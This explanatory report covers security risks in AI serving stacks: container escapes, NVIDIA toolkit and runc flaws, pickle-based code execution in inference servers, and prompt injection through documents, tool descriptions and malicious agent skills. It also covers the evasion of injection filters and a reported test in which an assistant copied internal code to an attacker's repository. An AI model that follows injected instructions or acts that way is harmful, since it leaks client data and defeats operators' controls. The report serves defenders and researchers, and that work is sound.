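Suppose a developer at the law firm copies a file with the vendors' keys into the gateway's image for a test, then deletes it in the next build step. The deletion only adds a marker in a later layer that hides the file from the running container. The earlier layer still contains the file, so anyone who can download the image can unpack that layer and read the keys.

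Many public container images contain leaked secrets. Morag (2025), in *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, reports on a one-month scan of Docker Hub, a large public registry that stores images. The scan found leaked secrets in 10,456 images from 205 accounts, according to Techzine's *Docker Hub contains treasure trove of 10,000+ images with exposed secrets*. That is about 50 images per account, so there are far fewer careless publishers than the image count suggests. According to heise online's *More than 10,000 Docker Hub Images Contain Secret Credentials*, keys for AI models were the largest group, with around 4,000, and 42% of the images contained five or more secrets.

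Developers often noticed the mistake and removed the key from the image, but Morag found that 75% of them didn't revoke it. Removing the key isn't enough, because someone may already have copied it.

Morag works for Flare, which sells monitoring for leaked credentials. The scan also doesn't show what share of all images have the problem. An earlier study at RWTH Aachen University is more useful for estimating that share. It examined more than 330,000 Docker Hub images and thousands of private registries, and found sensitive data in 8.5% of the material, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of Docker container images could be leaking security secrets*.

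An attacker who finds a working key in an image doesn't need to escape from a container. He can simply log in.

### What keeps a container in

Namespaces restrict a container's view of the machine. Each one gives the container's programs their own version of some part of the system, such as the list of running programs, the file tree or the network connections. A program in the agent's container can't open the gateway's files because its file tree doesn't include them.

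Linux control groups (cgroups) limit how much memory and processor time a container can use, so one container can't use up what the others need. A system-call filter blocks kernel requests the container doesn't need. Linux also divides the powers of root into separate capabilities, and the runtime normally withholds most of them, so root inside a container can do less than root on the host.

All of these restrictions depend on the shared operating-system kernel, so a single flaw in it may defeat every one of them.

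*From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, cites a classification of 223 container vulnerabilities. Of 88 common ones, 56.82% could breach a container with default settings. This suggests that the defaults alone are a weak defence. The figure doesn't measure the chance that an attack succeeds on a well-maintained machine today, since operators can patch known flaws and tighten the defaults.

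### Copy Fail

A flaw from 2026 shows how much a shared operating-system kernel can matter. Linux keeps the contents of recently read files in memory to avoid fetching them from disk again. It keeps one copy for each underlying file on the host, whichever container reads it. Containers whose images share a layer usually share the files in that layer, and therefore their in-memory copies.

Containers can normally share image layers safely because Linux makes a private copy of a shared file for any container that tries to change it. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) bypassed this step, letting a program with no special privileges overwrite the shared copy in memory, four bytes at a time.

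*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) describes two ways to use the flaw against containers. In the first, an attacker who controls one container changes a Python file that another container on the same host will load. The two images can have different names and owners, as long as they share the layer that contains the file. If the law firm built its agent and its gateway on the same Python base image, an attacker in the agent's container could run code in the gateway's container, which holds the vendors' keys. In the second, the attacker changes the copy of a program that the host runs as root. Im used this method to take control of the host on a rented Amazon machine.

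Neither attack changes anything on disk, so scanning the image or checking the host's files afterwards finds nothing wrong.

The flaw had been in Linux since 2017 and affected most versions, according to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape*, which advised administrators to patch shared machines and container hosts first. A working 732-byte exploit was already public. Operators who couldn't patch immediately could use a system-call filter to block the cryptography feature the attack depended on, which most containers never use.

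It's hard to say how often flaws like this will turn up. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports 5,976 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel so far in 2026. Linux's maintainers assign a CVE number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, so most of these probably don't help an attacker escape from a container. Others work only under certain conditions. For instance, one that the security company XBOW found with an AI system requires permission to administer the network, which an ordinary container doesn't have.

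Attackers can also use old flaws, because some hosts go unpatched for years. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting CVE-2022-0492, a four-year-old Linux flaw that iThome's *容器逃逸* lists under container escape.

### How a container gets a GPU

An ordinary container has no access to the host's GPU. Software on the host has to make the device visible inside the container and add the driver's libraries while the container is being created. On NVIDIA systems, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit does this.

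The cloud security company Wiz describes the steps. Docker or Kubernetes passes a request for a new container down to runc, a container runtime. On the way, the toolkit adds a hook to the request, which is a program that runc runs at a set point during setup. The hook attaches the GPU and the libraries. Then runc finishes applying the restrictions and runs the image's start command.

The hook runs on the host with high privilege, before many of the container's restrictions take effect. It also has to work inside a file tree that came from the image. If the image's author can make the hook use the wrong file, the error affects the host.

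### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaws

CVE-2024-0132, which Wiz found in September 2024, was a mistake of this kind. The toolkit checked where each compatibility library was in the image, then attached them one by one. Attaching the first could change where the path to the second led, so a crafted image could redirect that path to the top of the host's file system, which the toolkit then attached to the container. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the path changes between when the program checks it and when it uses it.

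The attacker could now read all the host's files but not change them. But the files included a socket through which Docker accepts requests, and a read-only file system doesn't stop programs from using sockets. Wiz used the socket to start a new container with full privileges, and so took over the host. Several cloud providers were vulnerable, and at some of them Wiz could have taken over a whole Kubernetes cluster that many customers shared.

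NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete. Wiz held back the technical details until February 2025, when NVIDIA had closed the remaining gap, CVE-2025-23359. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23359* rates its severity at 8.3 out of 10 and notes that it affected the default configuration. In the meantime, Wiz had found a less severe flaw that let a crafted image create files on the host. Wiz's *CVE-2024-0134* rates that flaw at 4.1.

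Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the next serious flaw, CVE-2025-23266 (severity 9.0), which had a simpler cause. One of the toolkit's hooks ran at a point in the setup where hooks inherit environment variables from the image's configuration by default, and its developers hadn't prevented this. Some environment variables control what code a program loads when it starts, so an image could make the hook load the image's own code and run it on the host as root.

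The attack worked because the hook, a privileged program on the host, accepted settings from an image that anyone might have written. Wiz needed only three lines of build instructions and a small file of code to exploit the flaw, and the attack didn't depend on timing or memory corruption. A safer design would start such a program with a clean set of variables and treat everything in the image as untrusted.

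NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Operators who couldn't upgrade could switch off the hook. Sources differ on which versions of the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's software for installing drivers and the toolkit on Kubernetes machines, are affected. Wiz lists 25.3.1 as affected, but MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the official record, gives 25.3.0 as the last affected version, which would make 25.3.1 the fixed version. The official record is probably right, since NVIDIA supplied its version numbers. Administrators can check which toolkit version their machines run.

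Another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw became public on 1 July 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* reports that the flaw could let an attacker run code and gain privileges, and offers no workaround apart from the update. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) rates its severity at 8.5. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates Amazon's fixed package to 20 July, so customers who relied on that package waited almost three weeks.

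| Flaw | Made public | Last affected toolkit version | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 1.16.1 | Read all the host's files, then gain full control |
| CVE-2024-0134 | November 2024 | 1.16.2 | Create files on the host |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 1.17.3 | The same as with CVE-2024-0132, despite the first fix |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 1.17.7 | Run code on the host as root |
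| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 1.19.0 | Run code and gain privileges |

Five flaws in under two years is a poor record for a program that runs as root on so many AI machines. Wiz's close scrutiny may partly explain the number, but the 2026 flaw belongs to the same class as the one from 2024, which suggests that the program's job is hard to do safely.

### Flaws in runc

The same kind of mistake occurs without a GPU. In November 2025, the maintainers of runc published three escape flaws at once, each with a severity of 7.3. Linux presents many of its internal settings as files, some of which control the whole host. To hide such a file from a container, runc places an empty file over it. According to *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025), the first flaw let an attacker swap the empty file for a link during setup, and runc would then give the container write access to whatever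 the link pointed to. The second flaw did the same through the container's console.

The third flaw could let an attacker redirect runc's own writes. Some of those writes switch on AppArmor or SELinux, two Linux security systems that restrict what a program can do, whichever user it runs as. An attacker could therefore disable a defence that would have stopped one of the other attacks. Sarai warned that neither system protects against the full version of this flaw.

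User namespaces are a stronger defense because they map root inside the container to an ordinary user on the host, who can't write to the dangerous files even if they are visible. This would have blocked the first two attacks. The runc maintainers recommend user namespaces for all containers, according to GCVE's *GHSA-9493-h29p-rfm2*. They no longer support runc 1.1 and earlier, so hosts running those versions didn't get a fix.

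A flaw from June 2026 was much less serious. An image could make runc create a few fixed links in a host directory or delete a file with one particular name. Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, rates the severity at 3.3 and couldn't find a likely way to do real damage with it. The attack worked under Podman and containerd but not under Docker, which covers the relevant directory before runc gets to it.

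Sarai believed in 2025 that crun and youki, two alternatives to runc, had flaws like the first three. *From Hypervisor to Container* cites an analysis of 59 vulnerabilities in 11 runtimes. Every exploit the researchers built worked because part of the host was exposed inside the container.

### Who can use these flaws

To exploit the toolkit flaws that Wiz found, an attacker has to get a host with the toolkit to run a crafted image. The three runc flaws from 2025 require a container with unusual mount settings (which files to attach where), and an attacker can put those settings in the instructions for building an image. The host doesn't need to be reachable from the internet.

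The drug company can easily get a malicious image onto the host, because it pays the cloud service to run its images. Many AI cloud services run customers' own images, which is why Wiz considered them most at risk. Other attackers could break into a registry and replace an image there, or persuade a developer to try a malicious one. CISA had recorded no exploitation of NVIDIAScape when it assessed the flaw in July 2025, but that was only a day after publication, so it is weak evidence that attackers haven't used the flaw.

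The supplier who wrote the contract is in a weaker position. Even if his hidden text gets the agent to run code, that code runs inside a container that has already started, after the hooks have finished. To exploit the hooks, he would also need permission to start new containers or change an image in the firm's registry. Copy Fail would suit him much better, because it works from inside a running container with no special privileges.

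So patching the toolkit does the most to protect a host from customers who bring their own images. Patching the host's operating-system kernel also protects it from code that arrives later, through a document or a compromised package.

### Stronger isolation

Wiz and Im advise against relying on containers alone to keep customers apart. The usual alternatives are a substitute operating-system kernel, such as gVisor, and small virtual machines, such as those Kata Containers provides.

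| | What separates the workload from the host | Main cost | How it gets a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Restrictions that the host's operating-system kernel enforces | Very little | The toolkit attaches the device and the host's driver libraries |
| gVisor | A substitute operating-system kernel that handles the container's system calls | Extra time for each system call | The toolkit attaches the device, and gVisor forwards GPU requests to the host's driver |
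| Small virtual machine | Its own operating-system kernel, plus the hypervisor | Extra memory and a slower start | Typically the host hands over a whole GPU, and the driver runs inside the virtual machine |

Both alternatives stop Copy Fail, according to Im, because the container no longer shares the host's copies of files in memory. They differ more when a GPU is involved. Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 also affected gVisor, since the toolkit attached the host's files to the container before gVisor could prevent it. On some versions of Linux, an attacker had to change the final step to gain full control, but the host's files were already exposed. gVisor also has to pass GPU requests to the real driver, so an attacker may still be able to reach a flaw in the driver.

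A host can pass the physical GPU to a virtual machine, as in the typical confidential computing deployment that *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes. The driver and the toolkit then run inside the virtual machine. An image that exploits the toolkit gains control of that machine, but it would still have to get past the hypervisor to reach anyone else. If the drug company is the only tenant inside, the exploit gives it control only of a machine it already rents.

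The drawback is that a GPU in use by one virtual machine isn't available to others, unless the operator divides it with a feature such as MIG or has several virtual machines take turns. This is expensive if each customer needs only a fraction of a GPU. GPUnion uses ordinary containers with the NVIDIA toolkit to get close to the GPU's full speed without the overhead of virtual machines. The paper also states that containers prevent any workload from affecting the host, but NVIDIAScape, which appeared the same month as the paper, July 2025, showed that a workload could.

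Virtual machines have weak points too, especially where the host shares files with them. In September 2026, Docker fixed two flaws in Docker Sandboxes, its product for isolating AI agents. Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that a malicious guest could use links to escape its shared folder and reach files and sockets on the host, and gives the flaws severities of 9.4 and 8.7. This resembles the mistake in runc and the NVIDIA toolkit, because a program on the host followed a path that somebody untrusted had written. Operators can reduce the risk by sharing as little as possible between the host and the virtual machine.

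The law firm's choice is easier than it might look from the table. The agent's container runs code that a model wrote, but it doesn't need a GPU, so the firm could put it in a small virtual machine at little cost. The inference server needs a GPU but runs only software that the firm chose. The drug company's container is the difficult one, because it needs a GPU and runs code that nobody at the law firm or the cloud company has seen. It would be safest to give the drug company its own virtual machine and its own GPU. That would also keep its code away from the page tables of the law firm's GPU, but the cloud company would lose the savings that led it to share the GPU.

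## How are models and their tools attacked?

The supplier who wrote the contract can hide instructions in its text, which goes straight into the law firm's model, and the model may follow them even though he can't start a container or change an image. Other attackers exploit ordinary programming flaws in the software that loads and serves the model, so they don't need the model to read anything. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide for Japan's AI Safety Institute, makes a similar division. Its eleven types of attack include prompt injection and, separately, code injection, which covers malicious code in model files.

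The two kinds of attack need different fixes. A programmer can correct the faulty line in an inference server and publish an update, which stops that attack on every server that installs it. When a model follows an instruction in a contract, there is no faulty line to correct. Developers can train the model to follow such instructions less often, and operators can limit what its tools can reach, but some attacks will still get through.

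### Why a model follows a document's instructions

A language model receives its whole prompt as one sequence of tokens. At the law firm, this sequence includes the standing instructions, the lawyer's question and the text of the contract. Markers separate the parts, and developers train the model to obey some parts and treat others as information, but this training only makes the right behaviour more likely. Tokens have no equivalent of the write flag in a GPU's page tables, so nothing outside the model enforces the difference between instructions and information.

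Databases once had a similar problem, because websites pasted visitors' text into database commands. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. This doesn't work for a language model, which has to interpret a document to be of any use. If the contract says that invoices must quote an order number and that assistants must open another file, the lawyer wants the assistant to apply only the first rule. Both are instructions, and only her intentions distinguish them.

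OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) calls prevention impossible in the general case but says developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

### Direct and indirect injection

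In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the assistant himself. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a test by Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm. The testers told a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and gave it an access token for a code repository they controlled. The assistant then copied sensitive internal code to that repository. It had permission to read the code, and the company had approved the destination website, so the testers didn't have to bypass any technical controls.

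In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in something the assistant will read later, such as a web page, an email or the supplier's contract. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between direct and indirect injection to papers from 2022 and 2023. The indirect form is the bigger worry for the law firm because the attacker doesn't need an account, and the lawyer using the assistant is honest and unaware of the attack. It also seems harder to train against. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against direct injection but higher ones when the attack came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

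### From a document to a tool call

Suppose a lawyer asks the assistant how much notice the firm must give to cancel its catering contract. The caterer has added a note in tiny grey print on the last page, asking any AI assistant that reads the contract to look up the office lunch menu too.

The model first outputs a tool call to fetch the contract from the document store. The agent runs the call and pastes the contract's text, including the grey line, into the next prompt. If the injection works, the model next outputs a tool call to fetch the lunch menu. The agent checks that the tool exists, that the file name is valid and that this lawyer may open the file. All three checks pass, so it fetches the menu and adds it to the prompt. The model then correctly answers that the notice period is 30 days, so the lawyer has no reason to look further.

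Every program here worked as its developers intended. The agent cannot distinguish the first tool call, which the lawyer wanted, from the second, which the caterer wanted, because both have the same form. The same sequence could fetch another client's file or make the agent run a program the caterer chose.

An attack is also harder to notice when the agent still gives the correct answer. Dziemian's team ran a public competition in which an attack usually counted only if the agent's reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, competitors had to write a fake marketing email that made the agent mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user would miss a deadline. Most agents log their tool calls, but few users will read a long log.

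### Tool descriptions and tool outputs

Instructions can also arrive with the tools themselves. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from late 2024. A company offers a tool by running a small program called an MCP server (unrelated to an inference server), and any agent that supports the standard can connect to it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) surveys how attackers could abuse MCP.

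If the law firm adds a currency converter from an outside company, the agent puts the converter's description in the prompt so that the model can use it when needed. In tool poisoning, the attacker hides an instruction in that description, for example to open a file before each conversion and include its contents in the request. The description can influence the model before anyone runs the tool, and could affect how the model uses the firm's other tools. Gaire and colleagues note that many applications don't show users the full description, so a lawyer who approves a currency conversion may unknowingly approve the hidden instruction too.

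The tool's output also goes into the prompt. A converter could return an exchange rate followed by an instruction, just as the fetch tool returned the caterer's grey line. Gaire's team consider the attack most severe when text from a source the agent can only read triggers a tool that changes something. Read-only access to a website is therefore risky if the same agent can also delete files.

A tool can also change after the firm has approved it. The converter's owner might run an honest service for months and then alter the description, and many applications wouldn't ask for approval again. One proposed fix has the provider sign each version of the description and the agent check the signature whenever it loads or calls the tool. Any change would then need a new signature and fresh approval. However, the signature shows only who approved the text, as with a signature on a container image.

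The main remaining defence is often a person who approves each action, and people get tired of doing that. The survey mostly collects demonstrations by other researchers, so it shows that these attacks are possible but not how common they are. It describes MCP as it was in 2025, and some of the weaknesses may no longer exist.

### How often injection works

Dziemian's competition measured this on a large scale in late 2025, when 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept accumulating at a steady pace, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound because the participants could see the conversation and knew which tool call they had to cause, while the supplier would have to guess both.

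But the competition also counted unskilled attempts by beginners. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test that used only very strong attacks, run by Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition. A single attempt against the same model succeeded 4.7% of the time, about nine times the competition's figure. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

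If each attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.047$, this gives 38% for ten attempts, close to the measured figure, but 99% for 100 attempts, far above the measured one. More attempts help an attacker a lot, but only up to a limit, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and almost every attack fails in others.

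Newer models resist attacks better. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in a more recent Gray Swan test. Most of the figures are from Anthropic's July 2026 report on Opus 5, as reported by Schneier on Security, and the Opus 4.8 figure is from The Decoder.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
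| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The two Gray Swan tests probably used different scenarios, so the difference between 33.6% for Opus 4.5 and 2.0% for Opus 5 doesn't reliably measure progress. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is better evidence. The comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic published it and its own models performed best, although an outside company built the test. Gray Swan has repeated its public competition several times in 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so newer attacks should keep appearing.

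Anthropic also reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. VentureBeat puts the figure for Opus 4.8 at about 31% before additional safeguards were applied. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers don't choose their attacks at random, so their success rate could be higher.

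Results from other tests are less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several model families, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded when another language model judged the outcome, and 15.4% when fixed rules did. The choice of judge alone can therefore change the result by about four percentage points. Models explicitly refused in at most 1% of runs, so an operator can't count on a refusal as a warning.

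The law firm has more reason to worry about the model it hosts itself. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections hidden in documents that a model had to turn into compliance records. Three small models that anyone can download and run failed 84% to 90% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed 10.7% of the time. The three small models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well do better. Still, a firm that moves confidential work from a vendor's model to its own small model for privacy could make injection much easier.

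Attackers will also get better tools. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that more capable models are generally better at writing prompt injections.

### Filters that look for injected text

An operator can add a filter that checks text before it reaches the model. Most filters look for known phrases or use a small model trained on examples of attacks. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested his own open-source filter on three collections of attacks that he hadn't used to design it. The pattern-only version caught about 92% of instructions that openly told the model to ignore its previous ones and about 99% of attempts to send data out, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections, which, like the caterer's grey line, contain no telltale words.

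Filters do much worse against attackers who know how they work. One of Munirathinam's detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of 20 after the attacker reworded them to evade it. The test was tiny, but he cites two larger studies from 2025 with similar results. In one, adaptive attackers got past eight published defences against indirect injection more than half the time. In the other, they got past twelve defences more than 90% of the time.

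Combining detectors helps somewhat. On 30 business documents with reworded injections, a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style found none, while a combination of detectors found 22. A full combination also caught all 20 attacks that an attacker had designed to evade the style detector. However, the attacker hadn't tried to evade the combination itself, so that result is probably too optimistic. Filters are worth having because they stop careless attackers with little effort, but the law firm shouldn't give its agent more access just because it has a filter.

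### Model files that run code

The other kind of attack can begin before the model reads any prompt. Developers have long saved models in a Python format called pickle. According to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, a pickle file contains data and instructions for rebuilding the original Python objects. Python carries out those instructions as it loads the file, so whoever writes the file can make the computer run almost any code.

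Suppose an engineer at the law firm downloads a model from a public website and loads it on the inference server. If the file is malicious, its code runs with all the server's privileges before the model produces any output. The model may still work normally, so testing its answers wouldn't reveal the problem.

Safer formats leave out the instructions. Safetensors, now common for model weights, has a header listing the name, type and size of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. This removes the whole class of attack, whereas a scanner that searches pickle files for suspicious instructions might miss some.

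A safer file format doesn't make a downloaded model trustworthy. The loading program could have bugs, and some models come with separate Python files that the user has to run. Someone could also have trained the weights to misbehave in certain situations, and no file format protects against that.

### How a leaked name opened up Triton

NVIDIA's Triton is an inference server that can run models from many frameworks. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an outsider could take control of the server by combining three flaws, none of which looks disastrous alone.

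Triton passes requests for Python models to a separate process. The two exchange data through a region of shared memory, which is faster than sending messages. The region's safety depended on outsiders not knowing its long, unpredictable name.

An attacker could send an unusually large request that made this component fail. The error message that came back included the region's full name.

Triton also has a public feature that lets customers exchange data with the server through their own shared memory. A customer gives the server the name of a memory region, and the server reads inputs from it and writes outputs to it. Triton didn't check that the region belonged to the customer, so an attacker could supply the leaked name and then use ordinary requests to read and change the server's private memory.

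That memory contained the messages that control the Python process, including pointers, which tell a program where in memory to find something. An attacker might be able to make the server run their code by altering these. Wiz held back the details of this step. The attacker needed no password, only a network connection to the server.

Wiz reported the flaws in May 2025, and NVIDIA published a fix on 4 August in version 25.07. A simple change, either a less detailed error message or a check on who owned the memory, would have broken the chain early. Operators who thought they weren't using the Python component may have been exposed too, because several other parts of Triton depend on it.

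Other researchers were finding serious flaws in Triton at the same time. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes two, both rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that could let a remote attacker crash the server. The researcher found them with standard scanning tools and some manual work. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) covers another, which an attacker could combine with other flaws to run code as root. Few people had probably looked closely at this software before.

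### One mistake in several inference servers

A large model often runs as several processes that send each other messages, on one or more machines. Many inference servers send these messages with a library called ZeroMQ. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that several of these servers unpacked incoming messages with pickle and didn't check who had sent them. Anyone who could reach the right network port could send a message containing code, and the server would run it.

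Oligo first found this vulnerability in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then saw nearly identical code in other projects. Developers had copied whole files from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM.

| Software | Flaw | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with a data-only format |
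| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the old engine unfixed; the newer default engine isn't affected |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that messages come from someone with a secret key |
| Modular Max | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with a data-only format |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | Fixed both in version 0.5.10 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-14890 | Had no fix when the flaw became public in July 2026 |

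According to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, the US government's record of the vLLM flaw, it affects only the old engine, and only when one model runs across several machines. The secondary machines connect to a primary one and trust what it sends. An attacker would have to take over the primary machine first, or redirect the network traffic between them, so the flaw is more useful for spreading from one machine to the rest than for getting in. Oligo describes it as fixed, but vLLM's maintainers decided not to repair the old engine because few people used it this way and the repair would have been difficult. They advise anyone who still does to keep the machines on a secure network.

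Oligo called SGLang's first fixes for unsafe pickle deserialization incomplete, and CERT/CC published two more flaws of this kind in March 2026. CERT/CC later reported another in *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026). Each affects only servers with a particular optional feature switched on. By July the maintainers had begun replacing pickle throughout the code, but the setting that allows it was still on by default. Fixing one entry point at a time clearly hasn't worked, and removing pickle altogether looks like the only lasting fix.

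Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so this isn't a count of vulnerable servers. Still, some operators are exposing internal connections that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach.

### What an attacker inside the server has

An inference server's container has the model's weights, both as files and in GPU memory, and every prompt and response passes through it as readable text. An attacker who takes over another kind of container often still has to go elsewhere for what he wants. At the law firm, an attacker in the inference server's container could read every client document that lawyers gave to the firm's own model, without escaping from the container or flipping any bits.

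The attacker could also change the model's answers. This is worse when an agent receives them, because some are tool calls that the agent carries out. The attacker could write these calls himself, without having to find a prompt that makes the model produce them.

He could also run his own programs on the GPU, which a Rowhammer attack requires. He still couldn't reach the vendors' keys, which would be in the gateway's container, but attackers have other ways into gateways.

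The supplier can't easily reach the inference server, because a sensible operator lets only the gateway connect to it. These flaws matter most where an operator has exposed the server to a wider network, or where an attacker already controls another container that can reach it.

### Malicious add-ons

Some attacks use text and code together. Many agents accept add-ons called skills, which are folders of written instructions that the agent loads when they seem relevant, often with scripts for it to run. A user who installs a stranger's skill lets that stranger supply both the agent's instructions and the scripts it runs.

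VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, analysed just over 3,000 skills for OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run on their own computers. Its February 2026 report, *From Automation to Infection*, reported that hundreds were malicious. A single publisher was responsible for 314 malicious skills, which claimed to do things like track finances or analyse social media.

One of these skills offered financial data from Yahoo. It contained almost no code, and no antivirus program flagged it. Its instructions included an ordinary-looking setup step that told the user to download and run another program before using the skill. On Windows the download was a trojan, and on a Mac it was a known program for stealing passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency.

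In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and found that 86.3% used this trick of a fake required program. Two accounts had published 81% of them. A few skills targeted the agent itself. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes some that change how the agent behaves in later sessions, so the effects could continue after the user has finished with the skill.

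It's hard to say how common malicious skills are. The 314 from one publisher alone equal about a tenth of the number VirusTotal had analysed. The security company Snyk, cited by Guo and colleagues, counted 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills in the same marketplace, or about 2%. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) found only 157 in a collection of 98,380, or 0.16%, but it may have missed some because it counted a skill only after confirming its harmful behaviour. VirusTotal examined one marketplace during a large campaign. A user's risk probably depends more on whether such a campaign is under way than on any long-term average.

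The marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them, and OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal to scan its marketplace, according to The Decoder. Scanning should catch repeats of the February campaign, but Guo's team found that tests can overstate how well it works. They generated over 3,000 more malicious skills, covering many kinds of attack, and ran each one in an isolated environment to confirm that it worked. The best specialised detector caught 98.4% of those with malicious code but did far worse on those with malicious instructions. The share that VirusTotal's scanner caught varied by 66 percentage points depending on which skills the team tested, and the scanner ranked near the top only on skills that attackers had published.

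The malicious skills that are hardest to detect split the attack between their instructions and a script. The instructions tell the agent to prepare a file, which the script later uses to do the damage. Each part looks ordinary on its own, so code scanners and filters for injected text can both miss the attack. VirusTotal advises users to run skills in an isolated environment and keep the agent away from passwords and personal data, which limits the damage even if every scanner misses the attack.

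## How can an injected instruction reach data on the GPU?

Suppose the supplier who wrote the contract wants to read a file about one of the law firm's other clients. The easiest way is to get the assistant to open the file in the document store with an ordinary tool call, which doesn't require an attack on the GPU. While a lawyer is asking the assistant about that client, the file's contents are also in GPU memory, as keys and values in the KV cache.

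The attacker has to do more only if he wants something the agent can't open, such as the model's weights, other lawyers' prompts or the drug company's data. Text can't read memory, so he would first need the agent to run code for him. That code might already have access to the data. If not, it would have to break out of its container or attack the GPU's memory directly.

### The stages of an attack

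NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* divides an attack on an AI application into five stages, which it calls recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. Blocking any one of them can stop or at least limit the attack.

In the recon stage, the supplier finds out what he can about the assistant, such as which documents it reads and which tools it has. This is hard because he can't query it. He then poisons the assistant's input by hiding an instruction in the contract. The hijack happens when the model reads the contract and outputs the tool call he wanted. The attack persists because the contract stays in the document store, so the instruction may work again whenever a lawyer asks about the contract. The impact comes when data leaves the firm or the assistant changes something it shouldn't.

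NVIDIA illustrates the stages with a worked example, not an experiment, in which an assistant answers questions using a company's internal documents and its public developer forum. The attacker writes a forum post containing an instruction in invisible characters. When someone asks about the post's topic, the application puts the post in the prompt next to the internal documents. The model follows the instruction and writes the documents' contents into a web address in its answer. The user's browser requests that address as it displays the answer, which sends the data to the attacker's server. Each step is simple, and none involves an attack on the container or compute layer.

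The framework also has a branch called iterate/pivot, for attackers who use a hijacked agent to extend the attack. Its examples, such as poisoning more documents or giving the agent new goals, mostly stay within the application. Escaping from a container or flipping bits in GPU memory would also be pivots, but the framework has no separate stages for these, so the rest of the attack chain has to come from research on the lower layers.

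### The confused deputy

The agent acts with the lawyer's permissions, so it can open another client's file even though the supplier can't. If the supplier's hidden text makes the agent fetch that file, the request passes the document store's checks. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone else.

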